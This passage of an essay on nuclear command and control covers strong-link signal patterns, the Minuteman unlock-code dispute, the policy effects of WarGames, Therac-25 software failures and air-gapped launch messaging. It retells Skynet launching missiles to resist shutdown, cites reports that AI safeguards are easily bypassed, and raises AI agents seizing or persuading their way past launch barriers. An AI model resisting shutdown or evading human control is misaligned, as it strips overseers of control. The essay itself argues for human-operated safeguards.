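The pattern's length of 24 leaves a margin for such doubts. Spray and Cooper reckon that the pattern could be 100 to 1,000 times less effective than the simple calculation implies and still be adequate. If it were 1,000 times less effective, the chance would be about one in 17,000, well below the one in a thousand set for the whole subsystem.

Some older strong links could reset after a mistake, so they needed a longer pattern. Spray and Cooper assumed that an electrical fault might go unnoticed for 30 days and keep generating attempts. At an illustrative rate of one attempt per second, the fault would generate about 2.6 million attempts, and random pulses would have roughly a one in seven chance of matching a 24-event pattern. One resettable model used 47 events, which would reduce the chance to about one in 54 million.

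### Keeping the pattern out of software

A long pattern gives little protection if a computer in the weapon system stores it, because a fault that triggered the computer would make it send all 24 events correctly. The Department of Defense therefore requires that the intent signal "cannot be stored in the weapon and must be entered by a human". Spray and Cooper say that the equipment carrying the signal should likewise pass on one event at a time and never hold a group of them.

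This rule also saves a great deal of engineering. A bomber or missile contains thousands of parts and many lines of computer code, and nobody can predict how all of it would behave in a fire. If none of it contains the pattern, engineers don't need to make that prediction. A software fault is then another source of stray pulses, as unlikely to produce the pattern as a damaged cable.

Designs that favour convenience can undermine the rule. One of Cooper's examples of an ill-advised design would let an operator produce 47 events with eight keystrokes. Software would generate most of the sequence, so an accident would have to imitate only the eight keystrokes. Spray and Cooper also advise against using the real pattern for training or routine tests, because some part of a complex system might record it. They recommend using a deliberately regular pattern that no real strong link would accept.

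These probabilities don't apply to a deliberate sender. The pattern for a given strong link is usually fixed and is not secret, so someone who knows it has no need to guess. The same would be true of a computer program acting for an intruder. A six-digit PAL code has only a million possible values, far fewer than the unique signal, but it is secret, custodians can change it, and the lock limits guessing. Protection against people and against software that acts with a purpose depends on the weapon's coded locks, its guards and the two-person rule. The unique signal adds a step that is supposed to start with a human action, but its designers did not intend it to identify the person.

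### The dispute over eight zeros

A code protects a weapon only if the people in charge of the weapon keep the code secret. Blair (2004) claimed in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that the Strategic Air Command kept the eight-digit unlock code for its Minuteman missiles set to 00000000 for years. The force grew to 1,000 missiles. He said the command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about locks delaying a wartime order.

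In a document for Congress, the Air Force denied that crews had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied with evidence from the Air Force's own records. A crew manual in force in 1973 listed eight zeros as the normal setting of the code switches. The launch checklist included turning a switch to unlock the missiles but had no step for entering a code. The checklist included that step by March 1978. Blair added that he and thousands of other former crew members could confirm that the switches stayed at zero during the firing procedure.

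The disagreement may be partly about words. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the launch equipment, so the Air Force could perhaps regard the zeros as a resting position rather than the code. But on either reading, the crew already had everything it needed to unlock the missiles. The command's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, supports him on this. It describes a programme to remove the unlock code from the control centres, so that crews would have to receive it in the launch order. The evidence that the old lock was no real barrier to the crew is therefore much stronger than the evidence about what to call the zeros.

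In *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied the public record on PALs, made a different objection, that Blair had confused PALs with use control systems. The correction matters for the history of NSAM 160, because Minuteman's lock was not among the devices Kennedy ordered for NATO weapons. It doesn't affect Blair's main point, that a coded control is worthless against people who already know the code.

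The 1977 change was made partly to save money. The Strategic Air Command wanted fewer missile crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it proposed letting one officer sleep while the other stayed on duty. With only one person awake, the two-person rule would no longer guard against an unauthorised launch, and the command needed a stronger lock as a technical substitute. Blair says that crews had already been sleeping on duty for years, in breach of the rule.

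Blair also cites an Air Force list of nearly 1,500 incidents involving its nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. Many may have been minor, since the list covers mechanical failures as well as security lapses. But in some cases, the people responsible for following the safety rules deliberately broke them.

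## What did WarGames and The Terminator show, and what did they change?

*WarGames* (1983) and *The Terminator* (1984) are Hollywood films in which the United States replaces the people in its launch system with a computer. Officials and journalists still refer to both when they discuss AI and nuclear weapons. *WarGames* also had a traceable effect on government policy on computer security in general, though not on launch control.

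### The plot of WarGames

WarGames opens with a surprise drill. Missile officers receive a launch order that they believe is real, and 22 per cent of the crews fail to turn their keys. An engineer at NORAD, the warning command, persuades the government to take the officers out of the control centres and let a computer called WOPR launch the missiles. WOPR constantly simulates nuclear wars to find better strategies. A teenager looking for unreleased video games has his home computer dial telephone numbers until it reaches WOPR. He thinks he has found a game and starts a simulated nuclear war, playing the Soviet side.

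WOPR shows the game on NORAD's screens as a real Soviet attack, and the officers prepare to retaliate. The computer's designer persuades the general to wait, and the bases supposedly destroyed then answer NORAD's calls. WOPR next tries to launch the American missiles itself and starts searching for the launch code. It stops only after the teenager makes it play noughts and crosses against itself, which teaches it that some games have no winner.

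WarGames combines all three routes to a launch. The teenager's call is an intrusion, the false attack on the screens is a deception, and the removal of the missile officers is delegation. Delegation makes the other two far more dangerous, because if the crews had still been at their posts, the computer the teenager reached could have frightened the general but could not have launched any missiles.

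The drill exposes a failure of the "always" half of the always/never requirement, and the engineer's remedy sacrifices "never". The real voting system offers a less drastic answer. If each crew refused 22 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and a launch needed two votes from five crews, the chance of a launch would be:

1 − 0.22⁵ − 5(0.78)(0.22⁴) ≈ 0.99

About one rightful order in 100 would fail. More would fail if crews refused for a shared reason, such as disbelief that a war had started, but the film's failure rate alone is a poor reason to replace the crews.

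The search for the code is also unrealistic. WOPR finds the ten characters one at a time. If each can be any letter or digit, there are 36¹⁰ possible codes, or about 3.7 quadrillion. A lock that confirmed each character separately would reduce the task to at most 36 × 10 = 360 guesses. Later permissive action links limit the number of wrong codes, which would have ended WOPR's search almost at once.

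### Skynet

In *The Terminator*, a soldier from the future explains in a few lines how the war began. People connected new defence computers to everything and trusted them to run it all, and the machines then decided to exterminate humanity. The sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), gives more detail. The military first fits its bombers with computers and flies them without crews. The bombers perform perfectly, so the government puts a system called Skynet in charge of strategic defence and removes people from the decisions. Skynet becomes self-aware, and when its alarmed operators try to switch it off, it fires American missiles at Russia because it expects the Russian retaliation to kill its enemies at home.

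*The Terminator* shows delegation, not a break-in or the deception of a president. An air gap would not have helped, because the government put Skynet inside the system. Skynet's operators are only "on the loop", meaning they can intervene but Skynet can act without their approval. They try to stop it too late.

Keys turned by hand would have been an obstacle to Skynet, but they might not have stopped it. If the government had kept its missile officers but given Skynet the command centre's codes, honest officers would have accepted its launch order as valid.

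### Other films about losing control of the weapons

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a 2026 AI Frontiers commentary that criticises the influence of such stories, suggests that *The Invisible Boy* (1957) was the first film to combine AI with nuclear weapons. The table compares *WarGames* and *The Terminator* with three other films.

| Film | What happens | Route | Real controls missing from the plot |
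|---|---|---|---|
| *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) | An American general sends bombers to attack without the president's approval, and a Soviet "doomsday machine" retaliates automatically | Delegation, after a human breach | Coded locks on the bombers' weapons |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | The United States gives a computer control of its missiles, and the computer joins its Soviet counterpart to rule both countries by threat | Delegation | Crews and keys |
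| *WarGames* (1983) | A teenager reaches a computer that has replaced the missile crews | All three | Crews and keys |
| *The Terminator* (1984) and its 1991 sequel | A computer in charge of strategic forces attacks when people try to switch it off | Delegation | Crews and keys |
| *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) | A rogue AI takes over one country's nuclear arsenal after another | Intrusion, helped by deception | Air gaps, crews and keys |

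*Dr. Strangelove*, which Stanley Kubrick adapted from Peter George's novel *Red Alert*, was more accurate for its time than it may now seem. By Blair's dates, American bombers did not get coded locks until 1970, six years after the film. The Soviet Union later built a partly automatic retaliation system, Perimeter.

*Colossus*, from a novel by D. F. Jones, is the most useful of these stories for thinking about isolation. The designers seal the computer inside a mountain so that no enemy can tamper with it. When it turns on them, the same barriers stop them from switching it off. Physical isolation protects whatever is inside, so it helps only if people decide whether to launch.

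### Willis Ware's advice

Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, who wrote *WarGames*, wanted the break-in to be believable, but they doubted that anyone could reach a military computer by dialling an ordinary telephone number. Lasker lived near the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, and its press office put him in touch with Willis Ware, the head of computer science. *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) reports that Ware had helped to design the software for NORAD's real computer. He told them that the computer was meant to be closed to outside lines, but that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends.

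Ware had been giving similar warnings since 1967, when he wrote a paper on the risks of computer networks. He argued that a computer alone in a guarded room was fairly safe, but that once people could reach it from elsewhere, a skilled intruder could get in and look through its files. The Pentagon was then preparing the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. In *Dark Territory*, his history of cyber war, Kaplan recounts that the project's chief scientist begged not to have to meet a security requirement. He compared it to demanding that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane carry 20 passengers for 50 miles.

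Ware also told the writers that the only completely secure computer is one that nobody can use. Command systems face the same trade-off between security and use. The officers who left a connection open were presumably trying to get their work done.

Lasker tells a similar story about the open line in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*. Both versions seem to depend on memories of conversations from around 1980, so they are reasonable but not conclusive evidence that the line existed. Even if it did, it led to NORAD, which detects attacks but does not launch missiles. An intruder there might have interfered with a warning. Ware's advice therefore makes the film's break-in and perhaps its false alarm plausible, but not its computer-controlled launch.

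The writers heard something closer to the film's main premise from General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD and whom Lasker recalls meeting on a tour of the base. Hartinger liked the idea of a film about keeping humans in the loop, and said the Defense Department was always pressing him to take them out so that the system could move faster. He mentioned past false alarms and said he slept well because he was in charge. This is one man's recollection of an informal chat, but it suggests that the pressure to automate was real.

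### From Camp David to a presidential directive

Lasker's parents had been friends of Ronald and Nancy Reagan, and he arranged through Mrs Reagan's office for the president to see the film. Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday he met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks. He put down his notes, described the plot at length and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether something like it could happen. A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think".

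The answer came from Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Kaplan explains that Latham knew how thoroughly the NSA had penetrated Soviet and Chinese communications, and expected other countries to do the same to the United States one day. "The problem" was therefore the weakness of military computers and communications in general. Kaplan does not report that Latham or Vessey thought an intruder could fire a missile.

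In Kaplan's account, Reagan's question started a series of memos and studies that led to the White House's National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), as the directive was titled, warned that computers and communications were "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access" and related attacks. It added that foreign nations already used the necessary technology extensively and that terrorists and criminals could use it too. Reagan made the NSA's director responsible for the security of government systems and set up a committee, chaired by the holder of Latham's post, to write detailed policy.

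The directive was meant to protect information, starting with computers connected to communications lines. Officials deleted at least one paragraph before releasing the text, and what remains contains nothing about nuclear weapons, launch crews or keeping a human in the loop.

Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, soon objected that the directive gave a secretive military agency a role in civilian and private computing, and Congress passed his law overriding the directive. The disagreement was more about who should be in charge than about whether the computers needed protection. GAO's *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), testimony from Congress's audit office on the bill, found that the directive already addressed much of the bill's purpose.

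Official papers contradict MEL Magazine's claim that privacy concerns prevented the directive's committee from ever forming. The National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee had written procedures, and the Systems Security Steering Group issued its *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) under the directive's authority. A letter from the National Security Council (1992) refers to a revised version of NSDD-145 that the president signed in 1990.

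### How much did WarGames cause?

Much of the work had begun before Reagan saw the film. Ware's warning was 16 years old. *Re: Orange book, the NSA, and the NCSC* (1993), a mailing-list post and so a weak source, mentions a Defense Department computer security centre that was operating at the NSA before the directive. NSDD-145 also replaced an existing policy on protecting telecommunications, which President Carter's administration had issued in November 1977.

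A member of the National Security Council staff gathered a small group to rewrite the 1977 policy, according to a CIA cover note dated 7 September 1983 and attached to an early version of the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The group first met on 29 August, less than 12 weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from an NSA draft. The note describes the addition of computers as a significant change of scope.

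These details fit Kaplan's account, since the rewrite began soon after the president's question and added the subject he had asked about. But neither the note nor the draft mentions the film or the question, and the NSA had its own reasons to want a larger role, so it might well have proposed the same changes without the film. The CIA (1984) objected the following February that the draft would make the NSA's director the dominant figure in government computing and take work away from other agencies.

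In *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), GAO judged the directive broadly in line with the recommendations in a House subcommittee's report on computer security.

*WarGames* probably sped up a policy that specialists already wanted and brought it to the president's attention. This mattered because Ware and his colleagues had failed to get such attention for years. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this the "WarGames Effect", in which experts help make a frightening film that then draws attention to their concern. Ware may not have intended this, since the writers approached him.

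Members of Congress watched clips from *WarGames* during hearings on bills against hacking, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018). The resulting law was a predecessor of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main federal law on hacking.

Claims that the film changed nuclear policy have much less support. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, told MEL Magazine that after Reagan saw it, both superpowers took weapons systems offline and put more people in the loop. He gave no evidence, and the released text of NSDD-145 contains no such order. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room at Camp David, denied that films shaped Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. The Washington Times (2018) concluded that *WarGames* reinforced the president's fear of nuclear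 war but did not create it. Both points are consistent with Kaplan's account, which concerns computers.

### Do the films help or distract today?

People who value the films' influence argue that they keep a real danger in public view. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, mentions *Terminator 2* and *WarGames* as part of the background to current policy on AI and nuclear weapons. His former colleague Chris McGuire recalls suggesting in 2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions, an idea Defense Department staff found "weird". *WarGames* was 38 years old by then, so knowing the story had evidently not convinced them that such a promise was necessary. McGuire gives more weight to a national commission on AI, which had recommended restrictions that year.

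Fiction can also introduce readers to dangers that the films left out. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* starts with *WarGames* and ends with *Dr. Strangelove*, but it is about AI that helps commanders find and attack an enemy's missiles before launch. If such an attack used conventional weapons, a promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear launches would not cover it, even though the attack might provoke a nuclear response.

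AI Frontiers takes the opposite view of the films' influence and says that stories about machines that launch missiles have drawn research money and political attention to a very unlikely event. It cites press coverage of a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. Such studies assume that a leader would hand the decision to a machine or follow its advice blindly. AI Frontiers argues that no leader would do either, because politicians trust their own judgement, autocrats guard their power and voters would be outraged.

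It argues that governments should focus instead on three ways AI could make people more likely to start a nuclear war. Rivalry over AI leaves states feeling less secure. Forged images, faulty analysis and overconfidence can cause leaders to misjudge an opponent. AI-assisted weapons that manoeuvre around sensors can leave leaders less time to decide. On this view, a treaty limiting such weapons would do more good than another promise about who can launch nuclear weapons.

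The criticism fits *The Terminator* better than *WarGames*. Most of the tension in *WarGames* comes from officers who believe a false picture on a screen, which is close to the misjudgement that the AI Frontiers commentary warns of. The commentary lists many organisations that have funded work on AI and nuclear war, but does not show that the money would otherwise have gone to the risks it presents as more serious.

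Its argument has a further difficulty. If voters' outrage helps stop leaders from delegating a launch, then whatever sustains that outrage is useful. Nobody seems to have measured how much of it comes from films, but four decades of Skynet have probably contributed. A campaign to persuade the public that the danger is imaginary could weaken that outrage and make delegation more likely.

Films can also dramatise the dangers that AI Frontiers considers more realistic. It discusses *A House of Dynamite* (2025), in which no machine takes control and an American president has about 18 minutes to respond to an incoming missile. The president complains that he and his team spent more time preparing for a Supreme Court nomination than for this decision.

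## Why use hardware and people instead of software?

In *WarGames* and *The Terminator*, the government replaces its launch crews with a computer. In the early 1980s, a Canadian manufacturer made a similar but smaller change to a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25. It left out devices that had physically blocked dangerous settings and relied on software instead. Six patients received massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, and engineers still cite the case to argue against trusting software alone with dangerous systems.

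### The Therac-25

The machine treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. It made X-rays by firing electrons at a target, and a filter then evened out the rays but absorbed most of them. The X-ray setting therefore needed a beam about 100 times stronger than the electron setting did. A turntable moved the right equipment for each setting into the beam's path. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

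An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits to prevent this. Its hardware could work without the computer, which only added convenience. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to carry all these safety devices over to the Therac-25. One computer moved the turntable, checked its position and turned on the beam. A single programmer had written the software. AECL's safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

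On 21 March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when her patient needed electrons, then quickly corrected the mistake. Because of a timing fault in the software, a correction that fast moved the turntable to suit the new entry but left the beam settings from the old one. The program did not check that the two matched, and the screen showed the settings as verified, so she turned on the beam. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. She pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did after a pause, and the beam hit him again. He had been prescribed 180 rads of radiation, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. Within three weeks of his accident, the same fault had given another patient in Tyler a fatal overdose.

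The Therac-20 contained the same fault. At the University of Chicago, fuses on a Therac-20 blew up to three times a week when new students were learning to use it. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the university, found that the students' unusual ways of correcting entries were triggering the fault. The protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, so the fault had never injured anyone.

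American regulators told AECL that fixing the software was not enough and that the turntable needed a hardware interlock. AECL also added a circuit that measured the radiation and shut off the beam after one pulse if the level was unsafe, whatever the software was doing.

Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on software alone, because AECL was also slow to investigate and told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. They advise treating all the software in a system as one component that may fail, and making sure that no single failure can cause an accident. They don't recommend giving up software in dangerous machines.

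### How far does the comparison go?

In nuclear weapons also, a physical barrier can stop the effects of a software fault that nobody knows about. The unique signal relies on the same principle, because no computer in the weapon stores its pattern. Leveson and Turner noted in 1993 that software was replacing interlocks in weapon systems, aircraft and nuclear power plants, and Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, found that this was still happening.

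The Therac-25 operator in Tyler set off the fault by accident. An intruder in a command system would look for faults and trigger them deliberately, which strengthens the case for barriers outside the software. Those barriers also have to resist tampering.

Hospitals also used the machine every day, so the faults were discovered within two years of the first known overdose. Nobody has similar experience of using command systems in a nuclear war. Carter (1984) wrote that even the best equipment and training could never remove all uncertainty about how those systems would perform.

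A radiotherapy machine is safe when it is off, so a clinic can postpone a treatment if an interlock trips without good reason, and regulators could recommend that hospitals stop using the Therac-25 altogether. A nuclear force must also fire when properly ordered, which is the "always" half of the always/never requirement, so its designers cannot simply add interlocks until they feel safe.

The most important difference between the interlocks on a radiation therapy machine and those on a nuclear weapon is that a sensor on the machine's turntable can detect what makes the beam dangerous, but no sensor can detect whether a nuclear launch is justified. A launch key shows only that someone turned it, so its value depends on what that person knows.

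### Can anyone test software well enough?

An engineer can test every setting of a simple device. A panel of ten on/off switches has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, settings, which one person could test in an afternoon. A program that reads two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Even that would miss faults that depend on timing, like the one in Tyler. Leveson recalls that engineers could test the older electromechanical systems almost exhaustively, so only random wear was left to cause failures.

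Testers can instead try a sample of inputs, but very low failure rates need very large samples. To be 95 per cent confident that a program fails less than once in a million challenges, they would need *N* challenges in a row without a failure, where:

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ = 0.05, so *N* ≈ 3 million

The challenges would have to resemble those of real use, and the testers would have to start again whenever anyone changed the program. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that life-critical software needed an exorbitant amount of testing. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, was more hopeful. He showed in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers could quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he doubted that this would be practical in every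 case. The disagreement is partly about how much reliability a system needs. Littlewood found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels anyone could justify scientifically were "relatively modest", and a launch system needs far more than that.

Unlike testing, mathematical proof can cover every input without trying any of them. Smith (1985), in a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, described slow but steady progress, including proofs for small operating systems. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. According to Leveson, nearly all accidents involving software have happened because the program correctly followed flawed requirements.

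Machine-learned systems are even harder to check, because they learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that someone has written out. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) say in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that it is difficult to trace how such a system reaches a conclusion, and that there have been too few nuclear crises to provide much training data. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* concludes that nuclear command systems should exclude AI, because nobody can give adequate assurance about it, and should minimise software where more dependable hardware would do.

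However, a modern chip may be as hard to inspect as a program, and *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* warns that someone could plant a weakness in a weapon's electronics at any point from manufacture to final assembly. Software also controls many hardware interlocks. The testing argument is therefore more a reason to choose simple devices than a reason to choose hardware. A switch that physically breaks a circuit is easy to check, but an interlock built around an elaborate chip might be harder to check than a very short program. The computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare made a similar point about programs in 1980, when he said that a designer can make a program so simple that it obviously has no faults, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones.

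A nuclear state could not do without computers entirely. Borning (1987) argued that warning times were so short that only computers could analyse the data and control the communications. The case against software is therefore strongest for the steps that authorise and fire a weapon, which are few and simple enough for people to carry out by hand.

### Copied attacks and trusted insiders

An intruder who finds a fault in a program may be able to exploit it on every computer that runs the program, from another continent and within minutes. Failed attempts do the intruder little harm. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* cites a finding by Congress's auditors that testers with fairly simple tools took control of weapon systems under development and went largely unnoticed.

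Launch keys are much harder to attack in bulk than software. A wrongful launch from an American missile squadron would take at least four willing officers, two in each of two control centres, and a plotter would have to recruit four more to launch from a second squadron. A software attack may take almost the same effort for fifty targets as for one.

AI could widen this difference, since many copies of an AI program can look for faults at once. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a workshop of 30 specialists, who expected AI to make hackers more efficient. Some suggested air gaps and certain fixed hardware designs to keep AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) from spreading between systems.

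The argument for physical keys is weaker against insiders, who are already on site and may have one. But an insider can do much more damage through software. A rogue missile officer still needs three accomplices and an unlock code. If software controlled the launch, a rogue programmer whose code ran in every control centre might need no accomplices, unless a colleague reviewing the code noticed the change. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* describes insiders as the hardest threat to counter in protecting the programs that scientists use to assess the American stockpile. A state that moved its launch controls into software would still have to screen its staff, and would also have to extend the two-person rule to everyone who could change the code.

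### The power to refuse

A missile officer can decline to turn a key, while a program carries out a valid command unless somebody has designed it not to. Participants at the Federation's workshop also observed that AI agents cannot feel the consequences of a nuclear attack. A person who can imagine those consequences may hesitate and ask for confirmation.

The crews' freedom to refuse an order also weakens deterrence, because an enemy who expected widespread refusals might think it could attack without retaliation. The American voting system limits this problem, since a squadron's missiles stay in their silos only if at least four of its five crews refuse. That many crews would probably refuse only if they shared a reason, such as the order arriving when the world seemed at peace, which is when refusal is most likely to be right. But the crews see so little of the evidence that they might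 also refuse a rightful order after a surprise attack.

A government that replaced its crews with software would no longer have to worry about refusals, but it still couldn't be sure of retaliating, because the software could be sabotaged. Workshop participants raised the possibility that an AI agent could take over a system and prevent a launch, and *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* describes how an attack on a bomber's computers could stop it from releasing its weapon.

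The Therac-25 shows that a person's power to stop a machine can be of very little use. Operators saw so many harmless malfunctions, about 40 on some days at one clinic, that they learned to ignore them. One operator involved in an overdose testified that her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose virtually impossible. During the first Tyler accident, the video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator had only the computer's false reading to go on. Leveson concludes that it is unrealistic to expect operators to catch a machine's errors without a way to detect them. The people in a launch system likewise need time and a separate source of information to make much use of their power to refuse.

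### Who answers for a launch?

If officers turn keys on a president's order, investigators can establish who gave the order and who carried it out. It can be much harder to establish who is responsible for a software failure. After a Therac-25 overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, but its engineers could not reproduce the fault, and the machine had kept no record that could have settled the matter. In one lawsuit, the lawyers could not get any information from AECL about the programmer, who had left the company. Su and colleagues report that accountability comes up repeatedly in international talks on autonomous weapons, although states interpret it very differently.

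Yet the person who performs the final act may not be the one at fault. Leveson notes that operators often take the blame for accidents that bad design caused. A missile crew that acted on a forged order would be in a similar position, and after a nuclear war there might be no court to hear the case. Responsibility is more useful before a launch, because people who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to question it. This applies more to the president and senior commanders, who see the warning data, than to the crews. A rule that only requires a person to turn the key could leave the crews with the blame for a decision made elsewhere.

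### Barriers that do not depend on the AI

One way to prevent an AI system from causing a launch is to make sure it never tries to. This requires confidence in how the system will behave, but according to the Federation's report, knowledge of how AI models fail is limited and hackers can get round the safeguards of supposedly secure models almost instantly.

A barrier that the AI cannot operate avoids this problem. The Therac-20's circuits protected patients regardless of why the software had called for a dangerous beam. Likewise, a switch that must be turned by hand will stop a program whether it is faulty, controlled by an intruder or pursuing its own aims. The designers don't have to predict which of these will happen, and the barrier does not weaken as AI gets better at writing or breaking software.

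An AI that could not turn a key might still persuade a person to turn it. A physical barrier also lasts only as long as people want to keep it. AECL gave up working interlocks because it trusted a computer to replace them, and a government could do the same.

### Why barriers need to fail independently

All these arguments depend on the barriers failing for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that a wrongful launch has to get past three barriers, each of which fails once in 100 challenges. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is:

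0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three at once. The shared cause occurs in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of challenges. Each barrier also fails separately with a chance of 0.009, and the chance that all three do so together is 0.009³, or about 0.0000007. The total is:

0.001 + 0.0000007 ≈ 0.001, or about one in a thousand

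The shared cause makes the system about 1,000 times less safe, even though each barrier works as well as before. The table shows how the result changes with the share of failures that have a common cause, and the effect of adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness.

| Share of failures from a common cause | Chance that three barriers fail together | Chance that four barriers fail together |
|---|---|---|
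| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1 per cent | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 per cent | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

A fourth barrier makes the system 100 times safer if the barriers fail independently, but it adds little if a common cause can make them all fail. In that case, designers would gain far more by removing the common cause.

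If the same software controls all the barriers, a single failure can defeat them all. Suppose one program reads the position of the launch keys, checks the unlock code and counts the crews' votes. People still turn the keys, but the keys are now only inputs to the program. A fault or an intruder in that program could record all three conditions as met when none of them was. Similarly, the Therac-25's software both moved the turntable and checked its position.

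A single fault can disable redundant hardware too. In 2010 a wrongly installed circuit card cut off launch crews in Wyoming from 50 missiles for an hour, according to *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*. Those missiles made up a whole squadron, whose five control centres are supposed to back one another up.

A designer might try to restore independence by having a different team write the program for each barrier. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli call the assumption that such programs fail independently "problematic" and say that experiments cannot justify it at very high levels of reliability. If each program failed once in a million challenges and a tenth of the failures were shared, testers would see a joint failure only once in ten million challenges on average. Teams that work from the same flawed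 specification may also make the same mistake in every program. A key, a coded lock and a second crew have less in common, though one convincing false order could still defeat all three.

The tenth in this example is invented, and nobody knows the right figure for a real system. Leveson distrusts such calculations because they tend to leave out whatever is hard to measure. After the Hamilton accident, AECL changed the suspect switch and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later gave this claim as one reason they had not suspected an overdose when a patient developed strange burns. Leveson prefers the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and does not allow predicted probabilities. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy had been losing a submarine about every three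 years. Over the next 54 years it lost none that were in the programme, although this was presumably due in large part to the programme's other rules.

*Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* recommends that the Pentagon identify the few essential functions of a nuclear command system and consider building a simple, entirely independent backup for them. It also recommends that people keep practising a minimum set of tasks by hand, so that they can check the computers' results and take over if necessary. Both measures would cost money and reduce convenience, and the essay acknowledges that users usually choose extra features over security. The Nautilus Institute paper also expresses doubt that the Pentagon will remove unnecessary complexity from its most important nuclear systems.

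## Are nuclear command systems really cut off from outside networks?

American officers have said publicly that the computers that carry launch orders to missile crews are not on the internet, and they were probably right about that equipment. If the whole command system were isolated in this way, an intruder, human or AI, could not get in through an outside network. But those computers are only one part of NC3, other parts cannot work without outside links, and the Pentagon is replacing much of the old machinery with modern networks.

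### A computer with no internet address

In 2014 CBS News' *Who's minding the nukes?* filmed a computer in an underground launch control centre in Wyoming that would receive a launch order from the president and still used large floppy disks. Major General Jack Weinstein, who commanded all the land-based missiles, told the programme that the age of such systems gave "huge safety" against cyber attack. He said engineers had analysed the entire network a few years earlier and found it extremely secure. "We're not up on the Internet," he added. The engineers had advised keeping it that way "for right now".

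The computer belonged to the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, or SACCS, which sends emergency action messages from command centres to the forces. In *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*, Insinna compares it to an early instant-messaging service. The Air Force replaced the disks with solid-state storage in June 2019. Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron looked after SACCS, said that its age made it secure: "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." An IP address is the number that computers on internet-style networks use to find one another. The Washington Times (2019) repeated the remark and wrote that the system was "considered unhackable".

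A computer without an IP address cannot receive ordinary internet traffic, which rules out the most common kind of remote attack. But this does not fully isolate SACCS, because it is itself a network that links many sites, and people keep changing what runs on it. Insinna reports that young Air Force programmers constantly rewrote the software on its 1970s hardware, including the screens that missile crews use. They presumably wrote the new code on modern computers, and someone then had to transfer it to SACCS.

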